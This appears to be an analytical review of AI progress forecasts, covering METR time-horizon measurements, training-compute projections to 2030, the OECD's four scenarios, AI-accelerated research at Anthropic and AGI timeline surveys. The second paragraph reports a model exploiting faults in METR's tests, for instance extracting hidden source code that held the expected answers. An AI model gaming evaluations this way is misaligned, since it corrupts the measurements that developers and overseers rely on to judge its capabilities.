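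METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure models precisely. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take at least eight hours, but it had human times for only five of those 31. None took more than 30 hours, according to METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, it fails too few to locate its limit precisely, and the fitted curve depends heavily on a handful of results. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

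By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level and that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Cheating also made the measurements less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

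The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human completion times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

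In November, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks by updating the measure with much longer and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the working-week figure refers to the 50% horizon, a rise from about 5 hours to 40 in a year would mean a doubling every four months. The seven-month trend would have given about 16 hours.

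The assessment of multi-day projects was therefore out of date within a year for well-specified software tasks, but it held up better for work that requires judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar weakness when testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

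In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap is very large and growing. Naam compared data on work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. These ratios are uncertain because Naam converted scores from a general capability index into METR-style horizons instead of measuring the horizons directly. Critics also objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the real horizons look too short. Even if the ratio were much smaller, a horizon of one working week on METR's tasks would correspond to a few hours of ordinary research work.

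## How fast capabilities could advance by 2030

AI agents' progress from well-specified software tasks towards ordinary jobs depends partly on how much more compute developers can give their models. The January 2025 Report projected that the largest training runs would use about 100 times as much compute as 2023's largest by the end of 2026, which has now arrived, and 10,000 times as much by 2030.

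### Training compute at the end of 2026

GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a hundredfold increase would be about 2 × 10²⁷. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times GPT-4's compute and a quarter of the amount projected for the end of 2026. Grok 4 was still on schedule, because 25-fold growth in the 28 months between the two models is about fourfold a year, the rate in the January 2025 Report. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so one may have reached the projected amount without outsiders knowing.

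The hardware for a training run 100 times the scale of GPT-4's probably existed. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated how many GPT-4-scale runs one site could complete each month, and expected Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, to more than double that number by the end of 2026. A site that can do 40 a month could finish the larger run in two and a half months if it did nothing else.

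Some leading models needed far less compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than five times the compute used for GPT-4. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN noted that the figure includes post-training, and a commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to have used more. The projection was about the largest runs, so McCandlish's statement doesn't refute it, but it does make the size of the largest run a worse guide to what the best models can do.

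Pre-training seems to have improved quickly in 2026. In November OpenAI published the "pretraining loss" of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The curve alone can't show whether the cause was more compute, better data or better algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls. Kaplan called loss a useful way to forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress in 2025.

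### Two totals for 2030

The 2026 Report estimates that training compute is growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI gives the same rate, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. But the Report gives two different figures for total growth by 2030. Its summary of key information projects 125-fold growth, while the main text projects roughly 3,000-fold growth if the trend continues.

Both totals are powers of the same annual rate:

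5³ = 125
5⁵ = 3,125

Counting from the end of 2025, the smaller figure is therefore three years of growth, only to the end of 2028, and the larger is five years, to the end of 2030. Four years of growth, to the start of 2030, would give a 625-fold increase. The 125-fold figure could instead describe slower growth of about 2.6-fold a year for five years, but the chapter does not explain the difference.

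Starting from Grok 4, 125-fold growth would produce a training run about 3,000 times the size of GPT-4's, well below the January projection of 10,000 times. Five full years of fivefold annual growth would produce one nearly 80,000 times the size of GPT-4's, close to the 100,000 times that the 2026 Report considers possible given trends in chip production. Reaching 100,000 times would therefore leave little room for setbacks.

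Another of the Report's calculations errs in the other direction, understating how much less compute models could need in its fast case. Better algorithms have let developers get two to six times more out of the same compute each year. At the upper end of that range, according to the Report, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But sixfold gains for four years would cut the compute needed about 1,300-fold. Savings of 10 to 100 times fit gains of two- or threefold a year.

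### Electricity, chips, data and money

According to the 2026 Report, none of the physical bottlenecks is likely to stop the growth of training compute before 2030. The largest training runs that year would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, compared with 1 to 5 gigawatts in the January 2025 Report. Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana should exceed 2 gigawatts. The United States is building enough power supply to support runs of about 10 gigawatts, partly by connecting data centres in different regions, but that covers only the lower half of the 2026 Report's range.

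Chips are a tighter limit than the Report suggests. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, but one AI company can keep growing during that time by buying a larger share of the existing supply. The Report cites an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined, so it had room to expand.

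A developer could not sustain fivefold annual growth in compute for long by taking a larger share of total capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that new computing capacity has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year must therefore roughly double its share of the total every year, and one that starts at 10% would have 80% after three years. Longer training runs can supply some of the growth. They have provided about a third of all growth since 2018, but Epoch AI warned that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

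The public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of high-quality text, and some models already train on nearly that much. Video could supply 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens, but a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, and developers would need new techniques for models to learn much from video. Models can also train on their own output, but this works best where a program can check the output, so a shortage of data is more likely to limit progress in law or medicine than in mathematics.

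Funding was the most uncertain input when the 2026 Report came out. The largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute, and the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Many businesses were struggling to adopt AI. A medical system that diagnoses as well as doctors in a study can take another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. If revenue disappointed investors, companies might cut their spending, which would slow growth in training compute.

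By late 2026 there was little sign of a slowdown in spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Not all of this money pays for training, and investors' willingness to continue in 2026 doesn't establish that they will be willing in 2029.

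### The four OECD scenarios

The 2026 Report uses four scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, because growth in compute isn't enough to predict this. The scenarios come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which judged all four plausible.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What would lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does a range of tasks that take people hours, but makes things up and needs detailed instructions and checking | Larger training runs and stronger reasoning stop paying off, investment or compute falls short, or no major new algorithms appear |
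| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant that remembers relevant facts and corrects errors, but can't reliably learn new skills | Scaling still helps, but less than before; reasoning transfers poorly to new fields; investors see lower returns |
| Progress continues | Works as an expert collaborator that completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people giving general direction | Compute and data keep growing, and developers overcome limits such as the inability to learn on the job |
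| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, pursues broad goals and revises them, but still mostly lags in physical work | Scaling continues or speeds up, algorithms improve greatly, and AI contributes more and more to its own development |

Unlike January's "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", the OECD scenarios describe the capabilities AI would have by 2030, so an observer that year could judge which came closest. They also add a stall, which widens the range. Like the January outlook, they have no probabilities attached, and the 2026 Report found little agreement among experts about which scenario was most likely.

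At the end of 2026, agents could finish well-specified software tasks that take a person about a week, while the OECD's "stalls" scenario has them finishing only tasks that take hours. But people still had to check much of the agents' work, as in that scenario. If progress stalled from 2027, AI would therefore be more capable than the OECD scenario describes, though perhaps no more dependable.

### Whether a plateau is likely

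Three leaders of the 2026 Report had already gone further under their own names. On the day the First Key Update appeared, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". They reasoned that the gains of 2025 had come largely without larger training runs, which suggested that developers still had clever techniques to find.

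This is reasonable evidence against an imminent stall, because it shows that progress didn't depend on a single method. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because one new technique doesn't guarantee another, and part of the gain came from scaling up reasoning training while that still took little compute. The judgement also fits three of the four OECD scenarios, including the one in which progress slows. The article and the 2026 Report therefore differ less than they seem to. The Report also found that current trends pointed to continued improvement, but it did not rank the four scenarios.

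In July 2026, a separate panel of scientists at the United Nations took a similar view of where AI capabilities are heading. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, and that by the time the evidence is clear enough to guide policy, it may be too late to act. This warning is about how capabilities compare with safeguards, and it gives no date for any particular advance. It is also not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report, since Bengio was one of two people who issued a message on the *Preliminary Report*'s release. The panel's next annual report is due to inform a meeting in New York in May 2027.

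### AI that speeds up AI research

The fastest scenario relies on a feedback loop. AI writes and runs the code for experiments, which lets researchers test more ideas. Some of those ideas improve training, so the next model is better at research. If each round makes the following one faster, decades of progress could happen in years.

The loop can also stall at the parts of research that AI does not speed up. If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for training runs, AI that made the coding instantaneous would only double the project's speed. Researchers also have to choose between vague goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm helps.

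The evidence in the 2026 Report is mixed. It cites the 2024 experiment in which AI agents beat engineers only over short periods, and a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants in the study estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in pace, with two years bringing as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction in general.

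The estimate rose to 18% for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The Report doesn't say whose estimate this was, but a rise to 18% makes sense only if it started from the superforecasters' 8%. They evidently thought that even AI that was very capable at research would probably not triple the pace.

In November 2026, after looking directly inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The top of that range equals the tripling in the pilot study, but it covers only one company, and there was no evidence that the pace would last two years.

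Outsiders can't properly check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still stronger evidence than anything available to the 2026 Report, because it concerns a company's overall progress rather than performance on a short test.

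### Forecasts of 2050 and 2027

Some AI progress has already been faster than experts forecast in 2025. The 2026 Report cites a Forecasting Research Institute study that gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The best overall score at the time of the study was about 25%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the same institute's regular survey, found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These famous mathematical problems carry million-dollar prizes and include the Riemann hypothesis. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year, yet the Riemann proof came the following year.

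In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much broader milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

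The experts' unconditional midpoint for AGI is later than the headline date, which is conditional. Multiplying their medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The definition also explains some of the gap, since a system could write software better than almost anyone and still not count as AGI because it can't manage a construction firm or costs too much.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects a narrower milestone first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026 they all thought this would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI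 would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group had been moving its forecasts earlier all year, but not this quickly. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR's assessment then changed their minds more than any other evidence. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

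They checked the new forecast in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave the second half of 2027. Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027, or later if they also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

These results agree fairly well, but several depend on data about the same company. The figure of 1.7 is also very uncertain. Raising METR's doubling to the power of 0.8, to isolate AI's 80% share, gives about that number, but the same calculation at the bottom of METR's range gives only 1.2, which would remove most of the reason for the sudden change. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, and had no firm explanation for why their earlier model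 had been wrong.

The disagreement with the expert panel is substantive, because AI that surpassed top experts at virtually all tasks would probably also meet most of the panel's definition of AGI. The panel answered before METR's November assessment and might give earlier dates now. It had already been too cautious about software. Its experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, is known to have overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.
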